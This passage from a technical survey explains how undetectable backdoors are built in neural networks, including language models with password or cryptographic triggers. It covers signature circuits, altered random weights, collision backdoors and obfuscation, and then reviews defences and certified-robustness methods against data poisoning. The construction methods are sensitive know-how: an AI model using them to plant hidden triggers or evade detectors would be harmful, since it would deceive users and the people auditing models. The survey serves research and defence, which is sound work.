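Goldwasser and colleagues' most general backdoor uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly sign a new message, even after seeing many signed ones. The attacker builds the backdoor as follows:

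1. Split each input into a main part m and a minor part z, such as the last digits of a number, which the attacker can change without anyone noticing.
2. Add a circuit to the classifier that uses the public key to check whether z is a valid signature of m.
3. If it is, let the circuit override the classifier's answer. Otherwise, leave the answer alone.

In the researchers' example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. For a fee, the company could then tell applicants how to change the last digits of the amount they request so that the classifier approves the loan.

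A backdoor based on digital signatures can be added to any classifier. The method assumes only that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, which is a very weak assumption by the standards of cryptography. A checker with black-box access cannot find an input on which the backdoored classifier and the original differ, because finding one would require forging a signature.

The backdoor can be detected from the weights, because Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the circuit. But even a checker who finds the circuit cannot activate it. Trigger inversion would therefore fail on this backdoor even with full access to the weights, though careful inspection of the network's structure might reveal it. The circuit need not stand out, since some signature schemes fit into four layers and would add no depth to a larger network.

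The backdoor is also non-replicable, meaning someone who sees many triggered loan applications still cannot produce a new one. This makes it hard to certify that a model resists adversarial examples. Even if a future training method produced classifiers with no adversarial examples, an attacker could add a signature check to one, and every input would then have an adversarial example that no outsider could find.

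Fine-tuning may not remove a backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can rebuild any network so that it gives the same answers but gradient descent never changes it. The rebuilt network is similar in size, with one extra layer, and is redundant enough that changing any single weight doesn't change its output, so every gradient is exactly zero. A buyer who tried to fine-tune it would notice, though, that training had no effect.

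### Tampering only with the random numbers

To hide a backdoor from someone who can read the weights, Goldwasser and colleagues turned to random Fourier features. In this method, the network's first layer consists of random numbers that training leaves alone. The network classifies an input x by the sign of

Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

Each gᵢ is a list of random numbers from a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve), and each bᵢ is a random shift. Training adjusts only the weights wᵢ.

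A malicious trainer picks a secret vector k and draws the gᵢ so that every product gᵢ·k is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an input shifts every cosine by about half a cycle. Since cos(t + π) = −cos t, every term changes sign, so the sum does too and the classifier gives the opposite answer.

To tell these gᵢ from ordinary Gaussian ones, a checker would have to solve the continuous learning with errors problem, even with access to both the weights and the training data. This problem is at least as hard as finding approximately short vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Much of the cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the difficulty of that lattice problem.

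The malicious trainer uses the agreed data and algorithm and tampers only with the random number generator. A proof that the stated code ran on the stated data would therefore not rule out this backdoor unless it also showed that the random numbers were genuine.

The researchers built a similar backdoor for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. The attacker makes the random weights vary slightly more along one secret direction that has few non-zero entries, and triggers the backdoor by shifting an input along that direction. Detecting the extra variation is the sparse PCA problem, which is presumed hard because of a conjecture that no efficient algorithm can detect a small group of nodes, all linked to one another, hidden in a large random graph. The guarantee is slightly weaker here, because a test's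 advantage shrinks towards zero as the network grows but may not become negligible in the strict sense.

These two backdoors are easy to copy. In the cosine network, anyone who sees an input with and without the trigger can subtract one from the other to obtain the key. Both backdoors also apply only to networks with one hidden layer whose random weights stay fixed. In most practical networks, all the weights start out random and are then trained, and Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether such a backdoor could survive that training.

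### Choosing the secret before the weights

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that, in the cosine network, someone without the secret key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the backdoor provides. The key is therefore of little use. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa construct a statistically undetectable backdoor that gives the trainer an ability outsiders provably lack under standard assumptions.

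The basic idea needs only a single list of n Gaussian weights, a = (a₁, …, aₙ). Let z be a list of n entries, each +1 or −1. For a typical choice of z, the product a·z = a₁z₁ + … + aₙzₙ has a size of about √n, which is 28 for a network that reads images of 784 pixels. An honest trainer simply draws a. A malicious trainer does the following:

1. Pick a secret z at random.
2. Pick a number b very close to zero.
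3. Draw an ordinary Gaussian list g.
4. Set a = g − ((g·z − b)/n) z, which makes a·z equal to b.

For example, suppose g = (0.9, −0.3, 1.2, 0.4), z = (1, −1, 1, 1) and b = 0. Then g·z = 2.8, so the trainer subtracts 0.7z and gets a = (0.2, 0.4, 0.5, −0.3), whose product with z is zero. The correction is large with four weights, but with 784 it is typically about 0.04 per weight, while the weights are around 1 in size.

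When the trainer adds z to an input x, the output of this step changes only by b. The inputs x and x + z therefore "collide", meaning the network treats them as almost identical.

The weights look normal because honestly trained weights have such collisions too. There are 2ⁿ possible choices of z, and for some of them the terms cancel almost perfectly by chance. The malicious trainer knows one of these choices, but anyone else would have to find a way to put plus and minus signs on n given numbers so that they nearly cancel. A solution with a sum of around 2⁻ⁿ almost certainly exists, but the best known efficient algorithms find only much larger sums.

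A full first layer has m such lists, one for each of its outputs, and the trainer uses the same z for all of them. Bogdanov and colleagues require m to be much smaller than n, so that the layer compresses its input. They prove two things about the resulting network. The total variation distance from an honest network is of order √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. The backdoor's strength is at least of order

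2^(n/m) / (β√(nm))

Strength is the smallest output gap that an efficient outsider can achieve with two different inputs, divided by the largest output gap that the trainer gets by adding z. A value above 1 means that the trainer has an advantage. β measures how much the later layers can distort distances. With n = 10,000 and m = 100, √(m/n) is 0.1 and 2^(n/m) is about 10³⁰. These are growth rates with unstated constants, so they do not give exact values for a particular network.

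The distance is above zero because the malicious procedure favours some sets of weights. If one set has twice as many near-cancelling choices of z as another, the ratio of the malicious trainer's probability of producing it to an honest trainer's is also twice as high. Most of the proof shows that the number of near-cancelling choices varies little between sets of weights when m is much smaller than n.

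A simple test detects almost all of the difference between honest and backdoored layers. The checker adds up the squares of all the weights in the layer. This total averages mn for an honest layer and about m less for a backdoored one, because each list has lost nearly all of its component along z. For a layer with m = 256 and n = 784, the averages are 200,704 and 200,448, with a standard deviation of about 634. Given an equal mix of honest and backdoored layers, a checker using this test would be right about 58% of the time. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that no test can beat guessing by more than the order of √(m/n), apart from a logarithmic factor.

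This half of the result does not depend on any unproved assumption. Only the claim that outsiders cannot find collisions of their own depends on lattice problems being hard.

### Limits of the collision backdoor

The proof covers networks that meet three conditions. The first layer must be a compressing matrix of Gaussian weights that stays frozen during training. The later layers must not shrink or stretch distances too much. Inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range, such as pixel values.

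The condition on later layers excludes most ordinary classifiers, because reducing hundreds of internal values to scores for ten classes erases some differences. The demonstration instead uses a network that turns small pictures of clothing into lists of numbers, so that similar pictures get similar lists. The frozen first layer has m = 256 and n = 784, and a simple classifier that used the network's output was about 89% accurate. In the example given, the network placed an altered picture of an ankle boot closer to the original picture than it placed a picture of another ankle boot.

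The attacker also cannot choose which wrong answer the network gives, as was possible with the stop sign and the yellow square. The backdoor only keeps the network from responding to a change that should affect its output. That could still do harm in a system that compares images, since an attacker could alter a picture and the system would treat it as unchanged. Adding a multiple of z also works if the multiple isn't too large, so the alteration can be bigger than one step per pixel.

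The demonstration is too small for the theorem to establish much about its strength. With m = 256 and n = 784, 2^(n/m) is only about 8, and dividing by √(nm) gives roughly 0.02 before accounting for constants or distortion.

Experiments on a single layer found a far larger advantage. With n = 100 and m = 10, 20 or 30, the planted z gave a product of length between 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the best of three other search methods reached 0.03, 0.09 and 0.13 respectively. But the researchers had made these products so small that the statistical guarantee no longer applied. They think it plausible that any test able to detect the difference would be impractically slow, but they have not proved it.

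A trainer can also use the same mechanism honestly, by publishing z to prove that they made the model. Nobody else could feasibly have found such a collision. The proof needs only two queries to the model.

### Obfuscated networks and language models

In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) extended white-box undetectability to almost any network, but only under the strong assumption that developers obfuscate their models before release, for example to protect trade secrets. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but is very hard to understand. They use indistinguishability obfuscation, which makes it infeasible to tell which of two programs was obfuscated if both are the same size and give the same output on every input.

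The attacker trains a network, converts it into a circuit of logical operations, adds a backdoor, obfuscates the circuit and converts it back into a network. An honest developer follows the same steps but adds no backdoor. The backdoor activates only if the input contains a valid signature and a secret password s that satisfies G(s) = t, where t is a value stored in the circuit. G is a pseudorandom generator, which expands a short random string into one twice as long that looks random.

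The proof replaces the backdoored circuit with the clean one in two steps:

1. Replace t with a truly random string. No efficient test can notice, because the generator's outputs look random.
2. Observe that almost no long strings are outputs of G. With passwords of 128 bits, the chance that a random t has a matching password is at most 2⁻¹²⁸. The backdoor can therefore almost certainly never open, so the circuit behaves exactly like the clean one, and obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable.

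The guarantee doesn't apply to a model released without obfuscation, and a buyer could refuse to accept an obfuscated one. The method also isn't practical yet. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical, and known forms of this obfuscation are far too slow for real networks.

For language models, they hide the password in the wording of a prompt. For example, a common misspelling could stand for 1 and the correct spelling for 0. They assume that a suitable way of hiding messages exists but don't build one, and they leave open how to make the language-model backdoor non-replicable.

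In *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (2024), Draguns and colleagues accepted a weaker guarantee so that they could build the backdoor. They put cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the design behind most language models. A checker with white-box access may notice the extra machinery, so the backdoor is not fully undetectable, but the checker still cannot feasibly find an input that activates it. The backdoor mainly threatens testing, because prompting the model would not reveal what the backdoor does.

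### Attempts on practical image classifiers

Two papers from May 2026 try to bring white-box undetectability to image classifiers in practical use. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) start with a network that someone else trained honestly. They alter its final fully connected layers, which turn image features into class scores. In selected columns of weights, they add a small change along a secret sparse direction and cover it with Gaussian noise. The trigger is a faint pattern that pushes the image's features along the first secret direction. Each layer passes the signal on, and the last raises the target class's score.

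On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 99.5% for a simple convolutional network, 93.5% for ResNet-18 and 99.6% for a small Vision Transformer. Across nine combinations of network and dataset, three detectors, including Neural Cleanse, had an average advantage of 0.12. This means they would classify 56% of models correctly if half were backdoored.

The researchers also prove that no efficient test can detect the backdoor if sparse PCA is hard. However, the proof compares the backdoored network with a copy of the original with Gaussian noise added, not with the original. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, object that ordinary training would not produce such a noisy copy.

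Choudhary and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter. If the original model classifies its inputs by a wide enough margin, the noise changes none of its answers, so the noisy copy is as clean as the original and a sound detector must accept it. This argument holds for a detector that judges only behaviour. But a buyer could reasonably reject any model with unexplained noise in its weights, and a buyer who has the original can find the changes by subtracting one set of weights from the other.

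The backdoored networks were also 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points less accurate than the originals. If the noisy copies gave the same answers as the originals, a simple accuracy test could distinguish them from the backdoored networks, at least when the drop in accuracy was large. The proof describes what happens as layers become very wide, so it does not guarantee undetectability for networks of the sizes tested.

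Eggen and colleagues conjecture, without claiming a proof, that a checker without a clean copy of the model cannot feasibly distinguish their backdoored weights from those of an honestly trained model. To build the backdoor, they find the direction inside a trained network that best separates two classes, such as a source class and the attacker's target class. They then amplify that direction in the weights of the final layer and optimise a trigger that pushes pictures along it. They tested the backdoor on ResNet18 and a Vision Transformer against five defences, including Neural Cleanse and fine-pruning (removing inactive parts of the network and retraining it). None neutralised the backdoor without making the model unusable.

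Every trained classifier has directions that separate its classes, so Eggen and colleagues conclude that an attacker can exploit what a network has already learned. This resembles TrojAI's natural trojans, and it makes a planted backdoor even harder to distinguish from an ordinary weakness.

The table sets out how far each guarantee goes.

| Backdoor | Networks covered | Tests that fail | Basis for the claim |
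|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check | Any classifier | Efficient black-box tests | Proof, if one-way functions exist |
| Altered random features | One hidden layer with fixed random weights | Efficient white-box tests | Proof, if lattice problems or sparse PCA are hard |
| Secret chosen before the weights | Frozen Gaussian first layer, restricted later layers | All tests, beyond a margin of order √(m/n) | Proof with no hardness assumption |
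| Password in an obfuscated circuit | Networks obfuscated before release | Efficient white-box tests | Proof, if one-way functions and the obfuscation exist |
| Cryptographic functions in a transformer | Language models | Efficient searches for the trigger | Cryptographic argument and experiments |
| Sparse changes under noise | Pretrained image classifiers | Efficient white-box tests, compared with a noisy copy | Proof, if sparse PCA is hard and margins are wide |
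| Amplified class direction | ResNet18 and a Vision Transformer | The defences tried | Conjecture and experiments |

### Catching a trigger when it arrives

A defender who cannot find a backdoor in advance may still recognise its trigger when it is used. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues model this as a game in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (2024). The attacker chooses an honest function f, and a trigger is then picked at random from the ordinary inputs. The attacker replaces f with a function f* that gives a different answer on the trigger but agrees with f on all but a tiny fraction ε of inputs. The defender is given a function and an input, and must decide whether the input triggers a backdoor.

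The random trigger is essential. If the attacker could choose the trigger in advance, they could also choose two functions that differ only on that input, and either could be the honest one and the other the backdoored one. A defender who saw one of them could only guess which it was. The attacker can't do this when the trigger is drawn at random after they have committed to f.

If a learning algorithm can efficiently learn functions of the relevant kind, the defender can use it as follows:

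1. Collect a fresh set of random inputs and label them with the suspect function.
2. Train a new function on those examples.
3. Compare the two functions' answers on the input in question, and raise the alarm if they differ.

The examples used to learn the new function almost certainly include no input affected by the backdoor. With 10,000 examples and an ε of one in ten million, the chance that any example is affected is at most 0.1%. If the learning algorithm is normally wrong on 1% of inputs, the defender is wrong at most about 1.1% of the time.

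Without any limit on computing power, whether the defender can win depends essentially on ε and the VC dimension, a standard measure of how varied a class of functions is. With realistic computing power, a defender can protect some classes without being able to learn them. Christiano and colleagues give the example of small decision trees. A random input rarely lands in one of an honest tree's most obscure branches, but a trigger has to land in an obscure branch, since otherwise the backdoor would affect too many inputs. The defender can therefore treat any input that lands in such a branch as suspicious.

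"Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation" proves that, for circuits in general, no efficient defender can reliably detect the trigger if indistinguishability obfuscation exists, even when the trigger is random. Large neural networks can imitate such circuits, so the paper's positive results do not automatically extend to them. Real attackers can also choose triggers that are not random draws from ordinary inputs, such as a stop sign with a yellow square or a loan application with a signature in its last digits.

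### Getting clean answers from a suspect model

A defender can also try to make a backdoor harmless without knowing whether it exists. In the simplest proposal, from Goldwasser and colleagues, the defender runs the model on many copies of each input, each with random noise added, and averages the answers. If the noise is much larger than the attacker's change, the original and the altered input get almost the same average. This holds no matter how an attacker built the model.

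The defender has to know roughly how large the attacker's change can be. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can use a larger change, or add an error-correcting code so that the hidden signature survives the noise. More noise protects better but makes the answers less accurate.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues developed a different approach in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), which relies on regularities in the correct answers. The idea is easiest to see with bits. Suppose that each input is a string of bits, and the correct answer f(x) is 1 if an odd number of certain bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. Let ⊕ mean adding bits without carrying. For any string r, it is then true that

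f(x) = f(x ⊕ r) ⊕ f(r)

Instead of running the suspect model h on x, the defender picks a random string r and computes h(x ⊕ r) ⊕ h(r). The inputs x ⊕ r and r are each completely random on their own, so even if x contains a trigger, the model is very unlikely to receive one. If h is wrong on 1% of all strings, this calculation is wrong at most 2% of the time. The defender repeats it with 11 different values of r and takes the majority answer, which is wrong less than once in 30 million times.

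The paper gives methods of this kind that clean one answer at a time when the correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial function of the input. Another method takes more computation but removes all backdoors at once, assuming that a few large wave-like components make up most of the correct function. All of these methods need only black-box access.

The assumptions are about the task, not the model, so an attacker cannot break them by building a cleverer backdoor. But they are very restrictive. Nobody has shown that the correct label of a photograph, or a good answer to a question, follows a simple formula of this sort. Removing backdoors without detecting them is therefore a promising idea, but it is not yet an available defence for most uses of large networks.

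### What a scanner can still show

For the networks covered by the white-box proofs, no efficient scanner can certify that a backdoor is absent, because a scanner that passes honest models must pass backdoored ones almost as often. Suppose models with a collision backdoor have a total variation distance of 0.1 from honest models, and a scanner wrongly flags 5% of honest models. It can then flag at most 15% of the backdoored ones. If 1% of available models had this backdoor, a pass would lower the chance of a backdoor from 1% to about 0.9% at best.

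These proofs show only that some backdoors cannot be detected. In most of the constructions, the attacker carefully sets the weights or the random numbers. Someone who plants 250 documents on the web controls neither. Ordinary training then determines how the model stores the backdoor, and nothing ensures that the result is hard to find. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that spectral methods work against poisoned data, which suggests that data poisoning is unlikely to produce an undetectable backdoor. The scanners that recovered planted phrases from language models are further evidence that many such backdoors leave traces.

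Nobody has shown, however, that poisoned training always leaves a trace, or that any scanner would find it. A clean scan is stronger evidence against a backdoor planted by an outsider who could only tamper with the data than against one planted by the company that trained the model. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier trained by an untrusted party has to assume the risk of a backdoor.

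## Proofs that bound what poisoned data can do

If the developer trains a model honestly, a proof can sometimes limit what an outsider who tampered with the training data could have achieved.

A poisoning certificate proves that a model's prediction on a given input would stay the same if the training data were changed within a fixed budget, such as 24 added or removed samples. An attacker who stayed within that budget therefore could not have changed that prediction.

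The certificate does not show whether anyone poisoned the data. A developer computes it from a dataset that may already contain poison. If the amount of poison is within the budget, the certificate guarantees that the clean version of the dataset would have led to the same answer. If the amount exceeds the budget, the calculation can still produce a certificate, but its guarantee does not cover the clean data. A certified answer can also be wrong, because a model may make the same mistake with or without an attacker.

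### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, obtained certificates for neural networks by training many of them on separate pieces of the data. Their method, known as DPA, works as follows:

1. Choose the number of models, k, and a hash function that turns each training sample into a whole number. For images, Levine and Feizi simply added up the pixel values.
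2. Divide each sample's number by k and use the remainder to assign the sample to one of k sets.
3. Train one model on each set.
4. Give the input to all k models and return the answer with the most votes.

The hash must depend only on the sample, so that adding or removing one sample changes only one set and therefore only one model. Training must also be repeatable, since otherwise a model might vote differently even though its data had not changed. Levine and Feizi therefore sorted the samples in each set and fixed the random seeds.

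The proof assumes that a single bad sample gives the attacker complete control of a model's vote. Moving one vote from the winner to the runner-up narrows the gap by two, so the number of additions or removals that the prediction can withstand is

ρ = ⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2⌋

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of votes for the winner and the runner-up, t is 1 if the runner-up wins ties and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down.

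Suppose that 250 models vote, 140 for "stop sign" and 90 for "speed limit", and that "speed limit" wins ties. Then ρ = ⌊49/2⌋ = 24. An attacker who controlled 24 models could change the count to 116 against 114, and "stop sign" would still win. With 25 models, the count would be 115 each, and "speed limit" would win the tie.

Altering a sample can count as two changes, because it removes the old version from one set and adds a new version whose hash may put it in another set. Two models can then change their votes, so a budget of 24 changes guarantees protection against only 12 altered samples.

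Levine and Feizi tested the method on handwritten digits (MNIST), small pictures (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs. The last column of the table gives the largest number of additions or removals at which at least half of the test images were still correctly classified and certified.

| Dataset | Models | Accuracy of the vote | Average accuracy of one model | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
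| MNIST | 1,200 | 95.85% | 76.97% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.36% | 49.54% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.16% | 56.39% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.65% | 35.17% | 5 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 89.20% | 73.94% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 55.90% | 35.64% | 4 |

The MNIST result covers 0.85% of the 60,000 training images, while the CIFAR-10 result covers 0.018% of 50,000. Using more models allows larger certificates but leaves each model less data to learn from. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, each model trained on about 50 images, and the vote was right only 44.52% of the time. The 3,000 MNIST models would take about 13.5 hours to train one after another on a single GPU.

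The certificates are much stronger if the attacker can change only the labels. Every model can then learn general features from all the images, and only the labels have to be divided among the models. On CIFAR-10, a version of DPA built this way tolerated 392 flipped labels, with a vote accuracy of 89.02%.

### Backdoors and later voting methods

DPA can also protect against backdoors, because the models vote on a triggered input as they would on any other. If the certificate for that input is 24 and the attacker contributed at most 24 samples, an ensemble trained without those samples would have given the same answer. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) therefore counts backdoors among the attacks that voting defends against, assuming that the trigger would not have fooled a cleanly trained model.

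Computing the certificate for a triggered input requires that input. The developer can certify ordinary test images in advance, but has to check the margin on each new input as it arrives. The deployer could send inputs with narrow margins to a person for review, though they are not necessarily attacks.

Later methods try to get stronger guarantees from the same data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each sample to train several models in a planned pattern, which gives every model more data while limiting how many models one sample can affect. Run-off election adds a second vote in which every model chooses between the two leading answers. Bagging trains each model on a random draw from the data instead of a fixed share, so its certificates are statistical.

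*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task needs n clean samples to learn, a training set of N samples can tolerate only about N/n poisoned ones. For a task that needs 1,000 pictures and a training set of 50,000, the limit would be around 50 poisoned pictures. If the conjecture is true, DPA is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, as long as its models learn from as few samples as possible.

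### Adding noise, and how large the trigger may be

DPA places no limit on how much an attacker changes a sample, whereas smoothing methods assume that each change is small and mask it with random noise. In RAB, which Weber and colleagues introduced in 2020, the developer adds Gaussian noise to every training image, trains many models on different noisy copies of the dataset, and averages their predictions. If the noise is large compared with the attacker's changes, noisy copies of the clean and poisoned datasets look much the same, so the average changes little.

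RAB's weakness is that it measures the change over the whole training set. If an attacker changes m images by a distance ε each, the total distance is ε√m, and the noise must grow with it. Levine and Feizi point out that on a task with 13,007 images of two digits, the largest certificate reported for RAB covered a total change equivalent to two pixels.

*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) combines noise with bagging, so that each model trains without most of the poisoned samples. The user sets four limits: the number of poisoned samples, the change to each one's features, the change to its label, and the change to the test input (the size of the trigger). The framework uses f-divergences, which measure how far apart two probability distributions are, to bound how much the attacker can shift the distribution of noisy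 training sets and test inputs.

The total variation distance is the simplest f-divergence to work through. Let each model train on k samples drawn at random, let P(s) be the chance that s of them are poisoned, and let the noise have standard deviation σ. If each poisoned sample has moved by at most ε and the trigger moves the test input by at most η, the total variation distance is at most

T = Σ P(s) · [2Φ(√(sε² + η²) / 2σ) − 1]

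The sum runs over s from 0 to k, and Φ(z) is the chance that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. No answer's average probability can change by more than T, so the prediction stays the same if the leading answer is ahead by more than 2T.

Suppose 1% of the samples are poisoned, k is 50, and both ε and σ are 1. About 60% of the draws contain no poison. Without a trigger, T is about 0.165, so the leading answer needs to be ahead by 33 percentage points. Bagging without noise would need a lead of 79 points, because it has to assume the attacker controls the result of every draw that contains poison. If the attacker can also add a trigger of size 1, the required lead with noise rises to 89 points. Rose and Oprea use sharper measures than total variation, so this calculation understates what their framework can certify.

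These certificates limit the trigger's size so severely that they cover faint triggers but not a conspicuous one such as the yellow square on the stop sign. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, turning one black pixel white is a distance of 1, and adding a white square of three by three pixels to a black background is a distance of 3. Rose and Oprea tested triggers of size 1 on MNIST and 0.5 on CIFAR-10. Even without a trigger, limiting the change to each training image had almost no benefit on MNIST by a distance of 2.

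The framework kept more than 45% certified accuracy against backdoors when telling ones from sevens with 2% of the training data poisoned. RAB's certified accuracy was trivial when more than 0.5% of the data was poisoned. The tests used 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10.

### Following every weight through training

*Abstract Gradient Training* produces certificates for a single model trained in nearly the usual way. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) replace each weight with an interval that contains every value the weight could have reached under any allowed attack. The intervals start with zero width, and each training step widens them:

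1. Run the batch through the network with intervals in place of weights, which gives a range for every output.
2. Work backwards to find a range for each sample's gradient.
3. For each weight, find the highest and lowest average gradient that an attacker could cause by replacing n samples.
4. Update both ends of the weight's interval.

A single replaced sample could have an enormous gradient, so training has to clip every gradient to between −κ and κ. The highest possible average for a batch of b samples is then

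(sum of the b − n largest upper bounds + nκ) / b

For example, suppose that in the first step four samples have gradients of 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.1 for some weight, and that κ is 1. Without poisoning, the average is 0.15. An attacker who replaces one sample can move the average as high as 0.425 or as low as −0.2. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight ends up between 0.0425 below its starting value and 0.02 above it. In a batch of thousands, replacing one sample would change the average far less.

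After training, the developer runs a test input through the network with the final intervals. The prediction is certified if the lowest possible score for the winning class is above the highest possible score for every other class. The guarantee assumes the attacker cannot change the initial weights, the order of the data or the training settings.

The method typically less than doubles training time, but its intervals can be much too wide. They are calculated as if the attacker could replace different samples for each weight, when a real attacker has to pick one set for all of them. The error builds up over training, and larger networks generally get weaker guarantees. Sosnin and colleagues often needed large batches or few passes over the data to get useful results.

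Their largest tests certified only part of a network. In one, they trained a small image network to recognise abnormal retinal scans, then fine-tuned its last layer on a new kind of abnormality. In batches of 6,000 scans, half of them of the new kind, certified accuracy stayed above the model's accuracy before fine-tuning until at least 600 labels per batch were wrong. The results for backdoors were much worse. Even with no poisoned data, allowing a trigger to change each pixel by 0.009 reduced certified accuracy on triggered inputs to below 50%.

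On MNIST with flipped labels, Sosnin and colleagues' method computed its bounds in a few seconds, while DPA with 3,000 models took about 20 hours. But DPA gave stronger guarantees in every case they tested. They had also reduced each image to 32 numbers, because interval bounds work poorly when there are many classes.

### Finding the worst attack exactly

Exact methods avoid the extra width by describing all of training as one optimisation problem. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) gives each training sample a variable that equals 1 if the attacker changes it and 0 otherwise. These variables must sum to at most n. Further equations describe every training step and the final test, and a solver then searches for the most damaging attack.

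Each solution the solver finds is a working attack, and the solver also computes an upper limit on the damage any attack could do. If an attack's damage equals that limit, no attack can do worse. If the solver runs out of time first, the upper limit is still a valid certificate.

The tests used tiny models with a single linear layer, trained on data from 80 iris flowers, 320 diabetes patients or 100 artificial points in two crescent shapes. With a limit of one hour per problem, the solver could prove which label-flipping attack on the crescent data was worst only when fewer than six labels were flipped. Earlier methods that track ranges of weights certified none of the predictions on these datasets.

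*Abstract Gradient Training* compares the speed and precision of the interval and exact methods on a 10-parameter model trained on 128 points, where the attacker could flip one label. The interval method took 2.2 seconds, and the widths of its final intervals added up to 339.7. The exact method took 54 minutes and reduced the total to 15.3.

### Differential privacy as a poisoning bound

Differential privacy was designed to stop a model from revealing whether a particular person's data was in its training set. It does so by limiting the effect of each sample, which also limits what a poisoned sample can do. A training method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one sample and any set S of possible models,

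P(model in S, given D) ≤ e^ε · P(model in S, given D′) + δ

The probabilities are over the randomness in training. A common method clips the gradients of individual samples and adds noise to their sum. A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee but requires more noise, which usually makes the model less accurate.

If δ is 0 and the attacker replaces m samples, the factor becomes e^(mε). Let p₁ and p₂ be the chances that a newly trained model gives the leading answer and the runner-up. The leading answer is certain to stay ahead if

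m < ln(p₁/p₂) / 2ε

With p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.05, this allows 14 replaced samples when ε is 0.1, but only one when ε is 1. According to Rose and Oprea, Ma and colleagues used differential privacy in 2019 to certify a model's overall accuracy, and Liu and colleagues extended the approach to individual predictions in 2023.

Differential privacy can also limit the chance that training produces a backdoor, which a certificate for one prediction cannot do. Training on unpoisoned data would almost never produce a model that misbehaves when it sees a particular phrase, and poisoning m samples can multiply that small chance by at most e^(mε). In the pretraining experiments, 250 documents were enough to plant backdoors. For that many documents, the factor is about 12 if ε is 0.01, but more than 10¹⁰⁸ if ε is 1, which makes the bound useless. A positive δ weakens the bound further. The guarantee applies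 to the training process, so it cannot show that a particular finished model is clean.

These proofs can also help with privacy. Some systems protect privacy by adding noise to each answer, and they can add less when a proof shows that changes to the data would not alter the answer. Sosnin and colleagues used interval certificates this way and kept accuracy close to that of a model without noise, at values of ε up to ten times smaller than the standard method needed.

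### Proving that no patch works on a finished network

Formal verification starts from a finished network and needs no information about its training data. A verifier tries to prove that no input in a defined set produces a forbidden output. Sosnin and colleagues explain that a sound verifier never certifies a false claim, and a complete one can also certify every true claim. Fast verifiers are usually incomplete, so they sometimes return no verdict on a safe network.

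Pham and Sun (2022) used formal verification to prove that no patch of a given size works as a trigger on every image in a given set. One way to prove this is to let the pixels under the patch take any value, keep the rest of each image fixed, and compute the range of possible scores for each class. If the target class can never score highest on one of the images, no patch can work on all of them.

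This simple check often fails because, for many pictures, some patch fools the network. The verifier then has to treat the patch as the same unknown in every picture and show that no single patch fools the network on all of them. This is much harder than checking each picture separately.

The resulting claim does not cover a larger patch, a colour filter or a trigger that depends on the content of the image. It also covers only the chosen images. Even if no patch works on all of 100 chosen images, one may work on 99 of them, and the network would still have a dangerous backdoor.

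Random sampling can partly solve that last problem. Suppose a patch works on 90% of all images. The chance that it works on all of ten randomly chosen images is about 35%, so a proof for one set of ten could succeed despite the backdoor about 65% of the time. If the verifier tries to prove the claim for ten independent sets, the chance that all ten proofs succeed despite the backdoor is about 1.4%.

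These proofs don't conflict with the cryptographic results on undetectable backdoors, because complete verification can take impractically long. A sound verifier run on the loan classifier that hides a signature check could not certify that no trigger exists, but it could not feasibly find one either, so in practice it would run out of time or return no verdict.

### Certificates for generated text

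Some recent certificates cover text that a language model generates. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, describe theirs as the first to do so. They split the fine-tuning data as in DPA, train a model on each part, and let the models vote on each token. All the models must then continue from the winning token, because changing one token affects everything after it. The certificate for a passage is the smallest certificate for any of its tokens.

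Ghitu and Wicker distinguish two guarantees. Stability means an attacker cannot change any token of the answer. Validity means the attacker cannot make the model produce a particular harmful output. Validity is usually easier to guarantee because the attacker has to get one specific token selected.

In the earlier example with 250 models, suppose that 140 vote for one token, 90 for another and 5 for a harmful one, with the other 15 spread thinly. An attacker needs to control 25 models to change the winner, but 74 to make the harmful token win, because that requires taking votes from both leading tokens. Taking 62 votes from the first and 12 from the second leaves those two with 78 each and gives the harmful token 79. With 73 models, the attacker cannot make the harmful token win, so the certified budget is 73.

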